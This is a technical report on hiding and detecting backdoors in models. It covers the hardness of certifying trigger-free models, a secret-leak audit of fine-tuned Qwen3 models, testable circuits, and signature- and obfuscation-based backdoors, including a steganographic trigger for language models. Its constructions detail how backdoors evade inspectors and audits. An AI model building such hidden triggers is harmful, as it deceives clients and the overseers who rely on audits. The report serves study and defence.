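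Models of this kind can be very shallow. A threshold gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with a fixed number. One such gate can evaluate the clause (x OR NOT y OR z) by checking whether x − y + z ≥ 0, which is false only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. One more gate checks that all the clauses are true. A formula with c clauses therefore needs c + 1 gates in two levels, plus a few levels to read the prompt and write the output. Requiring models to be shallow would thus not make the problem easy in general.

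Certifying that a model has no trigger is the opposite problem, and it is co-NP-complete. The class co-NP consists of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a single trigger proves that a model is not safe, while a proof of safety has to cover every input. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model. An honest supplier may have no practical way to prove that a circuit is clean.

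Having the base circuit for comparison does not make the problem easier in general. The client can feed both circuits the same input and XOR their outputs, but must then determine whether any input makes the result 1, which is again a satisfiability problem.

Feng and Stiller also consider repairs. They ask whether some change of limited length would stop every leak while preserving a given list of harmless outputs. This appears to be harder still, because it requires finding a change and then certifying the result. If the judge can identify a bad output from the output alone, an easy solution is to run the judge on every output and replace those it rejects. That would not help a lender, since approval is a legitimate output and a triggered approval is wrong only because of the application it answers.

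### When the output is partly random

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt may leak on some runs but not others. Feng and Stiller represent this randomness as a string of m coin flips. A client might tolerate a leak probability of up to 1% and want to certify that no prompt exceeds it. A single leaking run is then not enough to show that a prompt exceeds the limit.

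Even for one prompt, the client has to know what fraction of the 2^m strings of coin flips leads to a leak. Deciding whether this fraction exceeds a fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is complete for PP, which contains both NP and co-NP. Certifying all prompts against such a threshold is complete for co-NP^PP. Roughly speaking, even if a subroutine did the counting instantly, searching over prompts would still be a co-NP problem. With a threshold of zero, certification is only co-NP-complete, because one leaking run is then enough to refute it.

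Much of the extra difficulty comes from prompts whose leak probability is extremely close to the threshold. Suppose the client knows that either some prompt exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 or every prompt is at least 0.1 below it. Then 100 runs of a supplied prompt give the wrong verdict with probability at most e^-2 (about 14%). More runs reduce this probability further, but the client still has to find the prompt.

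The difficulty of certification also depends on where the randomness enters. If a model computes a table of output probabilities and draws from it once at the end, the client can add up the probabilities of the leaking outputs, which brings certification back into co-NP. This does not generally work for a language model that feeds each randomly chosen word into its next step.

### Attention models that a client can certify

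The hardness results concern general circuits, and certification can be easy for more restricted models. Language models use attention layers to combine information from different positions in a text. Each layer has one or more heads, and a head computes a weighted average of contributions from the tokens, the words or word fragments that make up the text. Suppose the token at position i has a positive weight b_i and a value v_i, and a model with a single head leaks when

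β + (Σ b_i v_i) / (Σ b_i) > 0,

where β is a constant. Multiplying both sides by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ b_i (v_i + β) > 0.

Every term now depends on one token, so the client can find the most dangerous prompt by choosing the token with the largest term at each position. With 1,000 positions and two possible tokens at each, this takes 2,000 evaluations, although there are 2^1000 prompts. If that prompt's total is not positive, the model never leaks.

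Feng and Stiller extend this method to models with local layers before the single global head. In a local layer, each position attends to only a short window of tokens. If each position depends on R tokens after the local layers, the running time grows exponentially with R, so it remains polynomial as long as R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt length. For example, two local layers with windows of four tokens give R = 7.

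The method fails with a second global head, because clearing two denominators multiplies sums together, and the best token at one position then depends on the choices at others. Exact certification with two heads is co-NP-complete, although the proof uses models in which the margin between leaking and not leaking is exponentially small. With two global layers of one head each, certification is co-NP-complete even when the margins are much larger. The polynomial-time result also assumes exact fractions and only a weighted sum after the last head. Working language models have many layers with many heads, so they are well outside the class known to be certifiable in polynomial time.

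### A planted-secret experiment

If the set of prompts is small enough, an auditor can try them all and measure how much a partial audit would have missed. Feng and Stiller did this with the openly available language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They fine-tuned the models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them, with three levels of refusal training. This produced six model states with eight secrets each, or 48 pairs of a secret and a model state.

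For each pair, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features: the model's assigned role, the wording of the request, the requested output format and the pressure applied to the model. The model always output its most likely next token. A response counted as a leak if it contained the whole secret, in plain text or in a common text encoding.

Running every prompt separately showed that 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tested 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in about 12 of these 30 pairs (41.06%). Most of the expected misses came from 13 pairs that leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If a pair leaks on only one prompt, 256 random tests have a 93.75% chance of missing the leak, and it takes 3,892 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

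Feng and Stiller also tested a guided auditor that favoured features of prompts that had already leaked. With 256 tests, it typically found 27.55% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random sampling. However, it missed 43.33% of the leaking pairs entirely, slightly more than random sampling would be expected to miss. The guidance does not help until the auditor finds a first leak, for the same reason that adaptive testing does not help to find a subcube.

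The complete check is conclusive only for those prompts and that way of running the model. When the researchers ran the same prompts in batches of eight, 31 pairs leaked. The additional pair leaked on a single prompt, and a separate search using other prompts also extracted its secret. These leaks were side effects of fine-tuning and were not designed to escape an audit. The rarest possible leak in this experiment, one prompt in 4,096, is as common as a trigger that fixes 12 bits.

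### Why hard problems do not automatically hide triggers

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why one scheme for hiding backdoors, based on the NP-completeness result, fails. The builder puts a satisfiable formula in each backdoored model and an unsatisfiable one in each honest model. This is meant to let anyone who knows a satisfying assignment trigger the backdoor, while a client would have to solve an NP-complete problem to detect it.

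If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm correctly decides satisfiability for every formula. Some algorithm may still be correct for almost all formulas, or for the one the builder chose. For example, the trigger test for a subcube is a formula that is trivial to satisfy.

Suppose instead that the builder finds a hard satisfiable formula Φ with n variables and uses it in every backdoored model. For each of the 2^n possible assignments y, there is an examiner A_y that evaluates Φ on y and reports a backdoor if the result is 1. Since Φ is satisfiable, at least one of these examiners has a satisfying assignment built in and is always right, so the backdoor is detectable.

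The client does not know which of the 2^n examiners to use, but the builder does, and has to put a satisfying assignment into every triggering input. Once one customer of the "profile-cleaning" service shows such an input to the bank, the bank can recognise every model that contains Φ.

Worst-case hardness does not guarantee undetectability. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some formula, but that formula can differ between algorithms, while undetectability requires a single way of producing models that defeats every fast algorithm. A builder could try drawing a new random formula, along with a solution, for each model. That would require a distribution of formulas on which satisfiability is hard on average, and nobody has proved that one exists, even assuming that P differs from NP. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore replace the formula with a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs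 are assumed to be hard to tell from truly random strings.

### Circuits designed for testing

Unlike the bank, a company that designs its own chips and outsources only their manufacture can choose a design in which a few tests reveal tampering. *Efficiently Testable Circuits* (Baig, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a compiler that converts any circuit into an equivalent one and supplies a short list of tests for it. The tests cover tampering that forces wires to 0 or 1, or inverts them, in any combination. If such tampering would cause a wrong output on even one input, it also causes one on at least one of the tests.

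A test can reveal a wire stuck at 0 only by making it carry a 1, and a wire stuck at 1 only by making it carry a 0, so the tests must put both values on every wire. Gałązka (2024), in *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans*, points out that deciding whether such tests exist for a given circuit is NP-hard, since deciding whether a wire can ever carry a 1 is a form of satisfiability. The paper's compiler avoids this problem by adding up to three control inputs and some exclusive-or gates to the circuit, after which four test inputs are enough to put both values on every wire. Connecting each wire to its own output pin would then expose any tampering, but a chip with a billion output pins is impractical. The compiler instead uses AND and OR gates and more control inputs to combine the wires into a few outputs.

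The compiled circuit has about 12 times as many gates as the original. If the original has n gates and depth d, the new depth is about d + log n + L·n^(1/L), where L is a small number the designer chooses. The list contains 4·2^L tests, and the chip needs 3 + L extra input pins and 2^L extra output pins. With L = 4, a circuit with a billion gates grows to about 12 billion and becomes about 740 levels deeper, but 64 tests are enough. By comparison, a trigger that prescribes 128 bits adds 128 gates.

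This compiler assumes that when a wire branches to several gates, tampering affects all the branches in the same way. *Efficiently Testable Circuits Without Conductivity* (Baig, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption, but the compiled circuit is about 23 times the original size and the tests detect tampering only with some probability. The method relies on the fact that if a wire should carry different values on two tests and tampering makes them equal, no change further along the wire can recover the difference. The compiled circuit sends random combinations of wires to its outputs, which gives the tests a reasonable chance of detecting this loss. For a circuit of 2^32 gates, 270 tests detect any harmful tampering with probability above one half. Repeating them ten times reduces the chance of a miss to below one in a thousand.

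Both compilers protect a fixed layout. As Gałązka explains, the manufacturer may change the values on the wires but may not add gates or connections. An ordinary backdoor adds gates, so it falls outside this protection, and one that checks for a 128-bit trigger could easily pass all 64 tests. A chip designer may be able to rule out such additions by inspecting the chip optically and comparing its layout with the design. The bank has no trusted design to compare with, because the supplier also designed the model.

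Gałązka also considers manufacturers who can replace the entire circuit. One defence uses a small trusted module that sends the same input to several untrusted copies of the circuit and stops if their outputs differ. If the manufacturer makes every copy err in the same way on about 1/T of all inputs, the copies have a fair chance of passing T random tests each. No simple scheme of this kind can therefore guarantee an error rate much below 1/T. A scheme with twelve copies achieves this rate up to a constant factor, but only if the inputs in use are random too. Someone who can choose an input can submit the trigger, and copies with the same backdoor will all give the same wrong output.

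## Trigger tests that only a key holder can satisfy

A subcube trigger that fixes 128 input bits to random values works like a password. It defeats a client who can only run tests, but anyone who reads the circuit or obtains one triggered input can learn it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the password with a digital signature. Their backdoor works in any model, and nobody without the signing key can make a new triggered input, even after reading the circuit or collecting existing triggered inputs.

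### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message to show who approved it. As NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* explains, a private key generates signatures and a different, public key verifies them. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen produces a signing key sk, which stays secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may see.
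- Sign takes sk and a message and produces a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

In the security game, a forger receives vk and may request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it did not receive from those requests. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that a new valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery.

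Signatures exist if one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. To sign a single k-bit message, the signer first draws two random strings for each position, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes f of all 2k strings. The signature reveals, for each position, the string that matches the message's bit, and the verifier applies f to check it. To sign any other message, a forger would have to invert f in at least one position. The scheme is safe for only one message, since signatures on 00 and 11 reveal all four strings and let anyone sign 01. John Rompel, building on work by Moni Naor and Moti Yung, proved in 1990 that any one-way function yields a scheme without this restriction, and that signatures cannot exist without one-way functions.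 Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would imply that P differs from NP.

### A signature in the low-order bits

Split each input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part has as many bits as a signature, say ℓ of them, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The builder puts σ and y where changes matter least, such as the lowest bit of each pixel in a picture. The trigger test T runs Verify on the message (w, y) and the signature σ, and the backdoored circuit is

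C'(w, y, σ) = y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and C(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The circuit contains vk, and the backdoor's owner keeps sk. To trigger the backdoor on a given input, the owner picks the desired output y, signs w together with y, and writes y and the signature over the low-order bits. This changes at most ℓ + 1 bits and leaves w unchanged, so every input has a nearby trigger for each of the two outputs. If the signature didn't cover y, a customer who bought an approval could turn it into a refusal, or the reverse, by flipping one bit.

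Unforgeability requires triggers to be a negligible fraction of all inputs, because a forger who picks all of x at random succeeds with probability equal to that fraction. In a scheme with 128-bit security, where forging takes about 2^128 steps, the fraction can be at most about 2^-128.

The same reasoning rules out very short signatures, because anyone could guess a 20-bit signature within about a million tries. Kölbl and Philipoom's *A note on SPHINCS+ parameter sets* compares signature schemes with 128-bit security. A signature takes 64 bytes in ECDSA-P256, which uses elliptic curves, 384 bytes in RSA-3072, and between 3,264 and 7,856 bytes in versions of SPHINCS+, which uses only hash functions. The theorem requires the input to be longer than the signature plus one bit, and a loan application made up of a few dozen numbers hardly has 512 bits to spare. The example of the bank and the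 last digits of the loan amount therefore fits a password better than a signature. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, by contrast, has 65,536 lowest bits, enough for the longest of these signatures, and changing them alters each pixel's brightness by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### From a difference to a forgery

The guarantee is that, given query access to both the base circuit and the backdoored circuit, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ. The proof is a reduction, which converts any algorithm A that finds such inputs into a forger:

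1. The forger receives a verification key vk, without the signing key.
2. It runs the honest training procedure to obtain a base circuit C.
3. It attaches Verify, with vk built in, to make C'.
4. It runs A and answers A's queries by evaluating C and C'.
5. When A outputs an input x = (w, y, σ), the forger submits (w, y) as its message and σ as the signature.

The two circuits agree on every input that Verify rejects. If A finds an input on which they differ, Verify must accept it, and the submission is a valid forgery. The forger thus wins at least as often as A succeeds, so A's chance of success must be negligible.

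The forger built C' without the signing key, so it can also give A the complete description of both circuits. The guarantee therefore holds even for a client who reads every gate.

The backdoor is also undetectable to a black-box examiner, which queries a single model and must decide whether it is honest or backdoored. The two models answer identically until the examiner queries a trigger, so its advantage is at most the probability that it ever does. A forger can run the examiner, check each query with vk, and submit the first one that Verify accepts. This forgery succeeds whenever the examiner queries a trigger, so the signature scheme's unforgeability makes the examiner's advantage negligible.

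Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that no efficient certifier can reliably verify robustness by queries alone. If a training procedure yields classifiers whose output never changes when the input changes slightly, adding the backdoor gives every input a neighbour with a different output. A reliable certifier would have to pass the original classifier and fail the backdoored one, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them by queries alone. The signature construction does not rule out a certifier that reads the circuit, but the same paper's backdoors in random weights do for certain kinds of network.

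Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as a minimal cryptographic assumption that suffices for black-box undetectable backdoors. Black-box undetectability alone does not require this assumption, because a random password achieves it unconditionally. The assumption adds protection against people who have read the circuit or seen triggers.

### Why seeing triggers does not help

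Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a backdoor with one secret value is replicable, since anyone who sees the value once can put it into other inputs. If a bank finds an application that a subcube backdoor approved and the base circuit would have refused, it can resubmit the application with one bit flipped at a time. The approval persists when the flipped bit is not part of the trigger and usually disappears when it is. For an input of n bits, n queries are enough to recover most or all of the trigger. A similar experiment with pairs of bits defeats the parity checksum described earlier, because two flips in the same group cancel out.

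When the trigger test checks a signature, changing any bit of a trigger almost certainly makes it fail. If the bank could find a changed version that still passed, it would have forged a signature.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both receive the full description of the backdoored model. One may also choose a polynomial number of inputs and have the owner turn them into triggers. An attacker succeeds by producing two nearby inputs to which the model gives different outputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with triggers, some attacker without them succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference. The definition compares attackers because the base model may already have such pairs of inputs, which an attacker could find without seeing any triggers.

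The definition also has to exclude reused triggers, because an attacker could otherwise succeed by pairing a trigger it has received with almost any neighbour. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the second input of the pair to differ from all the triggers received. Taken literally, this still allows the attacker to put an old trigger first, so it is safer to exclude old triggers from both positions.

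Neither input in a successful pair carries a valid signature, except with negligible probability. If one did, it would contain a new signed message or a new signature on an old one, and a forger could obtain it by running the attacker and supplying the triggers through its own signature requests. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the base model. An attacker without triggers can find such a pair too. It generates new signing and verification keys, puts the verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the first attacker on that copy, signing all the triggers itself. The resulting pair also works on the real model, because its success does not depend on which verification key the model contains.

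The proof requires the signature to cover every input bit outside the signature itself. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which restates the theorem for practical use, allows the signed message to be one specific feature of the input. A customer could then create new triggers without the key by keeping that feature and its signature and changing everything else.

Kalavasis and colleagues build a non-replicable backdoor by hiding a signature check in an obfuscated network. They consider the obfuscation essential because an inspector would otherwise see the secret key. That concern does not apply here, since verifying a signature needs only the public key.

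Hash-based schemes become less secure as the key holder issues more signatures, though a seller of triggers is unlikely to reach the limit. Each signature reveals some of a large stock of secret strings, and someone who collects enough signatures can forge a new one. *Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) lists versions of SPHINCS+ that allow about a million signatures at 128-bit security. One of them, with 3,632-byte signatures, still has 112-bit security after about 54 million signatures. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six further versions with fast verification and a limit of 2^24 signatures, about 17 million.

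### Counting the verifier's gates

The builder adds the verifier once. If the base circuit has one output bit, a three-gate selector chooses between its output and y, so

size(C') = size(C) + size(Verify) + 3.

The verifier's size depends on the security level and the message length, not on the size of the model. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, provides circuits for standard functions that can be used to estimate this size. These circuits use XOR gates, each of which takes three AND and OR gates to build.

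| Function | AND gates | XOR gates | Total in AND and OR gates | AND gates on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, one block | 22,573 | 110,644 | 354,505 | 1,607 |
| Keccak-f | 38,400 | 115,200 | 384,000 | 24 |
| AES-128 | 6,400 | 28,176 | 90,928 | 60 |
| 64-bit floating-point addition | 5,385 | 8,190 | 29,955 | 235 |
| 64-bit floating-point multiplication | 19,626 | 21,947 | 85,467 | 129 |

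AES-128 is a cipher, while SHA-256 and Keccak-f are the cores of hash functions, which condense long messages into short strings. Morris explains in *Sha256 Support* that the SHA-256 circuit combines a 512-bit block of the message with a 256-bit state to produce a new state. Hashing therefore takes about 700 gates per bit of message.

In the version of SPHINCS+ with 3,632-byte signatures, Fluhrer and Dang count an average of 720 hashes per verification. Part of the signature consists of 70 chains, and the count assumes eight hashes for each, though the actual number depends on the message. A circuit has fixed wiring, so it must allow for the maximum of 15 per chain, which raises the total to 1,210 hashes, or about 430 million gates. The verifier must also hash the message. In the greyscale image, w and y together contain about 495,000 bits, which fill 968 blocks and take another 340 million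 gates. The whole trigger test has around 770 million gates.

A trigger test for a subcube containing a fraction 2^-128 of all inputs needs 127 gates, so the signature test needs about six million times as many. The signature's trigger region may be far smaller than 2^-128, but that explains little of the difference, since checking all 29,056 bits that the signature occupies against fixed values would take only 29,055 gates.

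How much the verifier's 770 million gates enlarge a model depends on the model's size. They would far outnumber the gates in a lending rule that uses a few thousand, and would add 77% to a circuit with a billion. But a neural network does a multiplication and an addition each time it uses a weight, which takes about 115,000 gates in 64-bit arithmetic, so the verifier is only as large as about 6,700 of these steps. In a network with a billion weights, each used once, it adds about 0.0007% to the gate count. With 8-bit weights, each step takes under a thousand gates, and the verifier adds around 0.1%.

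A shorter signature does not necessarily mean a smaller verifier. An ECDSA signature takes up only 512 bits of the input, but verifying it requires arithmetic on 256-bit numbers. Multiplying two of these numbers takes 16 copies of a 64-bit multiplier. That multiplier has about 68,000 gates in the collection of Archer and colleagues, so each 256-bit multiplication takes over a million gates. Verification involves a few thousand such multiplications, so the circuit would have several billion gates.

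### Depth, and verifiers that fit in a few layers

The depth of the backdoored circuit is at most max(depth(C), depth(Verify)) + 2. A plain implementation of SHA-256 is deep because it processes blocks one after another, so hashing 968 of them can put about 1.5 million AND gates on a single path. Hashing the blocks separately and then combining the results in pairs reduces 968 successive hashes to 11, but roughly doubles the number of hashes for the message. Using Keccak-f instead of SHA-256 also reduces depth, as the table suggests.

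In neural networks, the trigger test can have constant depth. Goldwasser and colleagues let the signature include a record of the entire verification, with the value of every gate. The network then only has to check, for all gates at once, that each recorded value follows from the few values it depends on. A single unit combines the results with a very large AND. The backdoored network has depth max(c, d), where d is the depth of the original network and c is a fixed constant. However, the record has to fit into the input, and for the hash-based verifier above it would take hundreds of millions of bits, so the result applies only to very large inputs.

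They also describe a more economical version with a signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert, whose security rests on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices. The message m and the signature σ are strings of bits, and a signature is valid if

m · A_i · σ = t_i (mod q)

for every i, where the matrices A_i and numbers t_i belong to the verification key. Four layers can check this. The first multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. The second forms weighted sums of these products, subtracts the targets t_i and applies the function sin(πz/q), which is close to 0 exactly when z is close to a multiple of q. The third layer marks the results that are near 0, and the fourth checks that all of them are. Accepting near misses is safe because a forger cannot find even approximate solutions. The backdoored network has depth max(d, 4), though it may be wide. With a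 message and a signature of 1,000 bits each, the first layer needs a million units.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a verifier looks more like part of a trained network than an ordinary signature check does, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. A layer of sines would stand out in a network that otherwise uses only ReLU units.

### What a reader of the circuit sees

The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who can read the circuit, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier. An examiner with white-box access can therefore detect this backdoor easily. Tracing the circuit back from its output exposes the signature check, just as it would expose a subcube test. A program can also search for the published constants in standard hash functions, which an honest lending model has no reason to contain.

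Finding a signature verifier does not quite prove bad intent, because Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier built classifiers that check signatures in their inputs as a defence against malicious alterations. The evidence of a backdoor is that a valid signature makes the circuit output a bit taken from the input instead of the base circuit's result.

A reader who finds the verifier can test whether any input is a trigger but cannot produce a trigger. The client can still remove the backdoor by setting the verifier's output to 0, which restores the base circuit on every input. Alternatively, the client can keep the verifier and use it to detect every trigger submitted.

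The builder must still hide the verifier. The backdoors in random weights from the same 2022 paper can withstand inspection, but they are replicable, because anyone who has one trigger and the input it came from can recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone inspecting the model, and doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation alone was enough. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both in a setting where honest trainers also obfuscate their models.

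## Hiding the region from someone who reads the circuit

A signature check stops outsiders from making triggers, but anyone who reads the circuit can find the check and switch it off. To hide it, Kalavasis and colleagues add a second condition to the trigger test, based on a pseudorandom generator, and then run the whole circuit through an obfuscator. If honest developers obfuscate their models too, no efficient examiner can tell honest models from backdoored ones, even with their full descriptions.

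### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is a public, efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The one used here turns λ bits into 2λ bits. It is secure if every polynomial-time algorithm has only negligible advantage in distinguishing PRG(s), for a random seed s, from a truly random 2λ-bit string.

Very few strings of that length are outputs of the generator. A toy generator with 2-bit seeds might map 00, 01, 10 and 11 to 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. There are 16 four-bit strings, so a random one has a seed with probability 1/4. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, the probability is at most 2^128/2^256 = 2^-128. Someone with unlimited time could check whether a string has a seed by trying them all. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish strings that have a seed from those that don't.

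Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Signatures already require one-way functions, so the generator adds no new assumption.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator is a randomised program that takes a circuit and outputs another circuit for the same function. It provides indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no polynomial-time examiner can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other with more than negligible advantage, even if the examiner knows both original circuits.

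The two exclusive-or circuits at the start of this report have four and five gates, counting NOT gates. If a developer adds one useless gate to the smaller circuit and then obfuscates one of the two, nobody can efficiently work out which circuit they started with.

The guarantee covers only circuits that compute the same function. A backdoored circuit and its base circuit differ on the trigger region, so the guarantee does not directly imply that obfuscation will hide a backdoor. The construction uses the generator to address this problem.

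### The circuit

Split the input into three parts, x = (w, u, σ). The slots u and σ occupy bits that are easy to change, such as the low-order digits of each number, and w is the rest. The builder draws a random seed s*, computes z = PRG(s*), and generates a signing key and a verification key vk. The trigger test is

T(x) = 1 if PRG(u) = z and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts, and 0 otherwise.

The backdoored circuit C' returns the output of a second circuit D when T(x) = 1 and the output of the base circuit C when T(x) = 0. For a classifier, D can output a constant. The owner triggers the backdoor by writing s* into the first slot and a signature on w into the second.

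The circuit contains z but not s*, so a reader who found the comparison with z would still have to invert the generator to satisfy it. However, every trigger reveals s*, so the backdoor would be replicable without the signature.

The generator adds few gates compared with the signature verifier. It can use the seed as an AES-128 key and encrypt two fixed blocks to produce 256 bits. This takes about 182,000 gates: 90,928 for each encryption and 255 AND gates to compare the result with z. Checking a 128-bit password takes 127 gates, and the hash-based signature verifier described earlier takes about 770 million.

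### Why the obfuscated circuits look alike

The proof goes from the backdoored circuit to the base circuit through an intermediate circuit, C_r, which is used only in the proof. C_r is the backdoored circuit with a different string r in place of z. We assume for now that all the circuits have the same size.

1. Replace z with a truly random string r of 2λ bits. Suppose an examiner could tell an obfuscation of C' from an obfuscation of C_r. One could then attack the generator: take a string that is either an output of the generator or truly random, build it into the circuit, obfuscate the result and run the examiner. The examiner's answer would reveal which kind of string it was. This works because building the circuit requires only z, and never s*.
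2. With probability at least 1 − 2^-λ, the random string r has no seed. In that case no input can satisfy PRG(u) = r, so the trigger test always outputs 0 and the circuit never follows D. C_r then computes exactly the same function as C.
3. Since C_r and C compute the same function, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

Adding up the losses, an examiner's advantage in telling an obfuscation of C from an obfuscation of C' is at most

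(advantage against the generator) + 2^-λ + (advantage against the obfuscator).

All three terms are negligible. The published proof writes PRG(r) in one place where r itself is required. Step 2 would fail with PRG(r), because a stored value of that form always has a seed.

Step 2 is also why the generator doubles the length of its seed. A generator that added only one bit could have a seed for half of all possible output strings, so C_r might well have a working trigger. With t extra bits, the chance that C_r has one is at most 2^-t.

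The argument holds even if the examiner also has the base circuit C, because iO is secure even against examiners who know the original circuits. So even a client who has C cannot efficiently find an input on which the two circuits differ. Hiding the backdoor does not depend on the signature, because in C_r the first condition already fails on every input.

### The circuits must have equal size

C_r is larger than C because it also contains the trigger test, the circuit D and the selector. The definition of iO allows an obfuscator to reveal the size of the original circuit, and practical designs generally would, since larger circuits have larger obfuscations. A client who knows the network's architecture can work out how large the honest circuit should be, and might notice the extra gates.

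Kalavasis and colleagues compare the obfuscation of C directly with the obfuscation of C'. They pad the two circuits to the same number of output bits but not to the same number of gates, so their theorem, as written, does not follow from their definition of iO.

This is easily fixed by having the honest developer add useless gates to C until it is as large as C'. The proof then works as above. Any useless gates will do, because iO hides what they are. However, honest developers must now pad their circuits to leave room for a backdoor they don't intend to add. For a circuit with a billion gates, leaving room for the hash-based signature would mean adding 770 million useless gates.

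A builder can sometimes meet the size condition without the honest developer's help by shrinking the base circuit before adding the trigger test. If the combined circuit is no larger than the original C, the builder can pad it to the size of C, and iO applies without changes to the honest circuit. In a circuit with a billion gates, the 4% reduction mentioned earlier would free enough gates for the generator but far too few for the hash-based verifier.

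Such padding is common in proofs that use iO. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that some applications need it. The paper also shows how to replace the padding with a public random string of the same length, which keeps the secret part of the obfuscated program close to the original's size. Honest developers would still have to publish that string with every model.

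### From a network to a circuit and back

An honest developer trains a neural network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network, because that is what the client expects to receive. A dishonest developer does the same but adds the trigger test before obfuscating.

Suppose the network takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs one such number. Suppose also that it is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most L·δ. As noted earlier, a circuit that reads only the first k binary digits of each input can come within L/2^k of the network's output. The circuit's size and the conversion time are polynomial in n, k and the number of bits in the network's parameters. With L = 100 and k = 20, the error is at most about 0.0001. Each further digit halves this bound, so even a very large L requires only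 a few more digits.

The circuit also inherits some smoothness from the network. If two inputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, the circuit's outputs differ by at most

L/2^(k−1) + L·δ.

The second term bounds the change in the network's output, and the first covers the rounding error at both inputs.

The return journey is harder, because binary digits jump and the output of a ReLU network cannot. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a construction by Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani that deals with these jumps as follows:

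1. Make 2n + 1 copies of the input, each shifted slightly further upwards than the last. The largest shift is half of 2^-k.
2. Extract the digits of every coordinate in every copy. To find the next digit, the network subtracts the digits it already has, compares the remainder with the value of the next digit, multiplies the difference by a very large number and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. For one number, this takes on the order of k layers and k² units.
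3. Run the circuit on each copy, with min for AND, max for OR and 1 − x for NOT.
4. Sort the 2n + 1 results and output the median.

Digit extraction can fail only when a coordinate lies very close to a multiple of 2^-k. The shifts are spaced so that each coordinate causes a failure in at most one copy, which means at most n of the 2n + 1 copies fail. The median of their outputs then lies between two correct results. If inputs within 2^-k of each other always give circuit outputs within ε of each other, the new network's output is within 2ε of the circuit's.

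For an honest circuit, the smoothness bound gives ε = 3L/2^k, so the network after the round trip is within 7L/2^k of the original, or about 0.0007 in the example.

The theorem guarantees only that the new network's size is polynomial in n, k and the number of gates. The network is large because it contains 2n + 1 copies of the circuit. Take an image classifier with 784 inputs and a million 8-bit weights, each used once. At up to a thousand gates per weight, its circuit has up to a billion gates. The new network contains 1,569 copies, or up to roughly 1.6 trillion ReLU units, even without obfuscation. If every input is an exact multiple of 2^-k, as with stored pixel values, a single copy shifted by half a step would be enough.

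Undetectability survives the conversion. An examiner who could tell the final networks apart could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart, by converting them first.

The trigger still works, although the proof of this has a gap. The proof applies the smoothness condition to the backdoored circuit, which does not satisfy it because changing the last digit of a trigger can change the output from 1 to 0. The trigger works anyway because the owner submits numbers with exactly k binary digits, so every shifted copy except the unshifted one has the same first k digits as the trigger. At least 2n of the 2n + 1 results therefore equal the chosen output, and so does their median.

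Turning an input into a trigger changes it very little. If the builder reserves the bits after the first k' of each coordinate, no coordinate changes by more than 2^-k', and n(k − k') bits are available. In a 784-pixel image, one bit per pixel is enough to hold a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit elliptic-curve signature.

Kalavasis and colleagues point out that adding noise to the input would disrupt this particular backdoor. If a client randomises all the reserved bits, a trigger has only a negligible chance of surviving, and the client does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers expect that other constructions could get round such defences, since a builder who anticipates the noise can put the trigger elsewhere.

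### A version for text

A language model takes text, which has no low-order digits. The construction for language models therefore assumes a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt so that another function can recover it. The trigger test extracts the hidden string, applies the PRG to it, and compares the result with z. If they match, a second, malicious language model produces the output. Text is already discrete, so converting a language model into a circuit requires no rounding.

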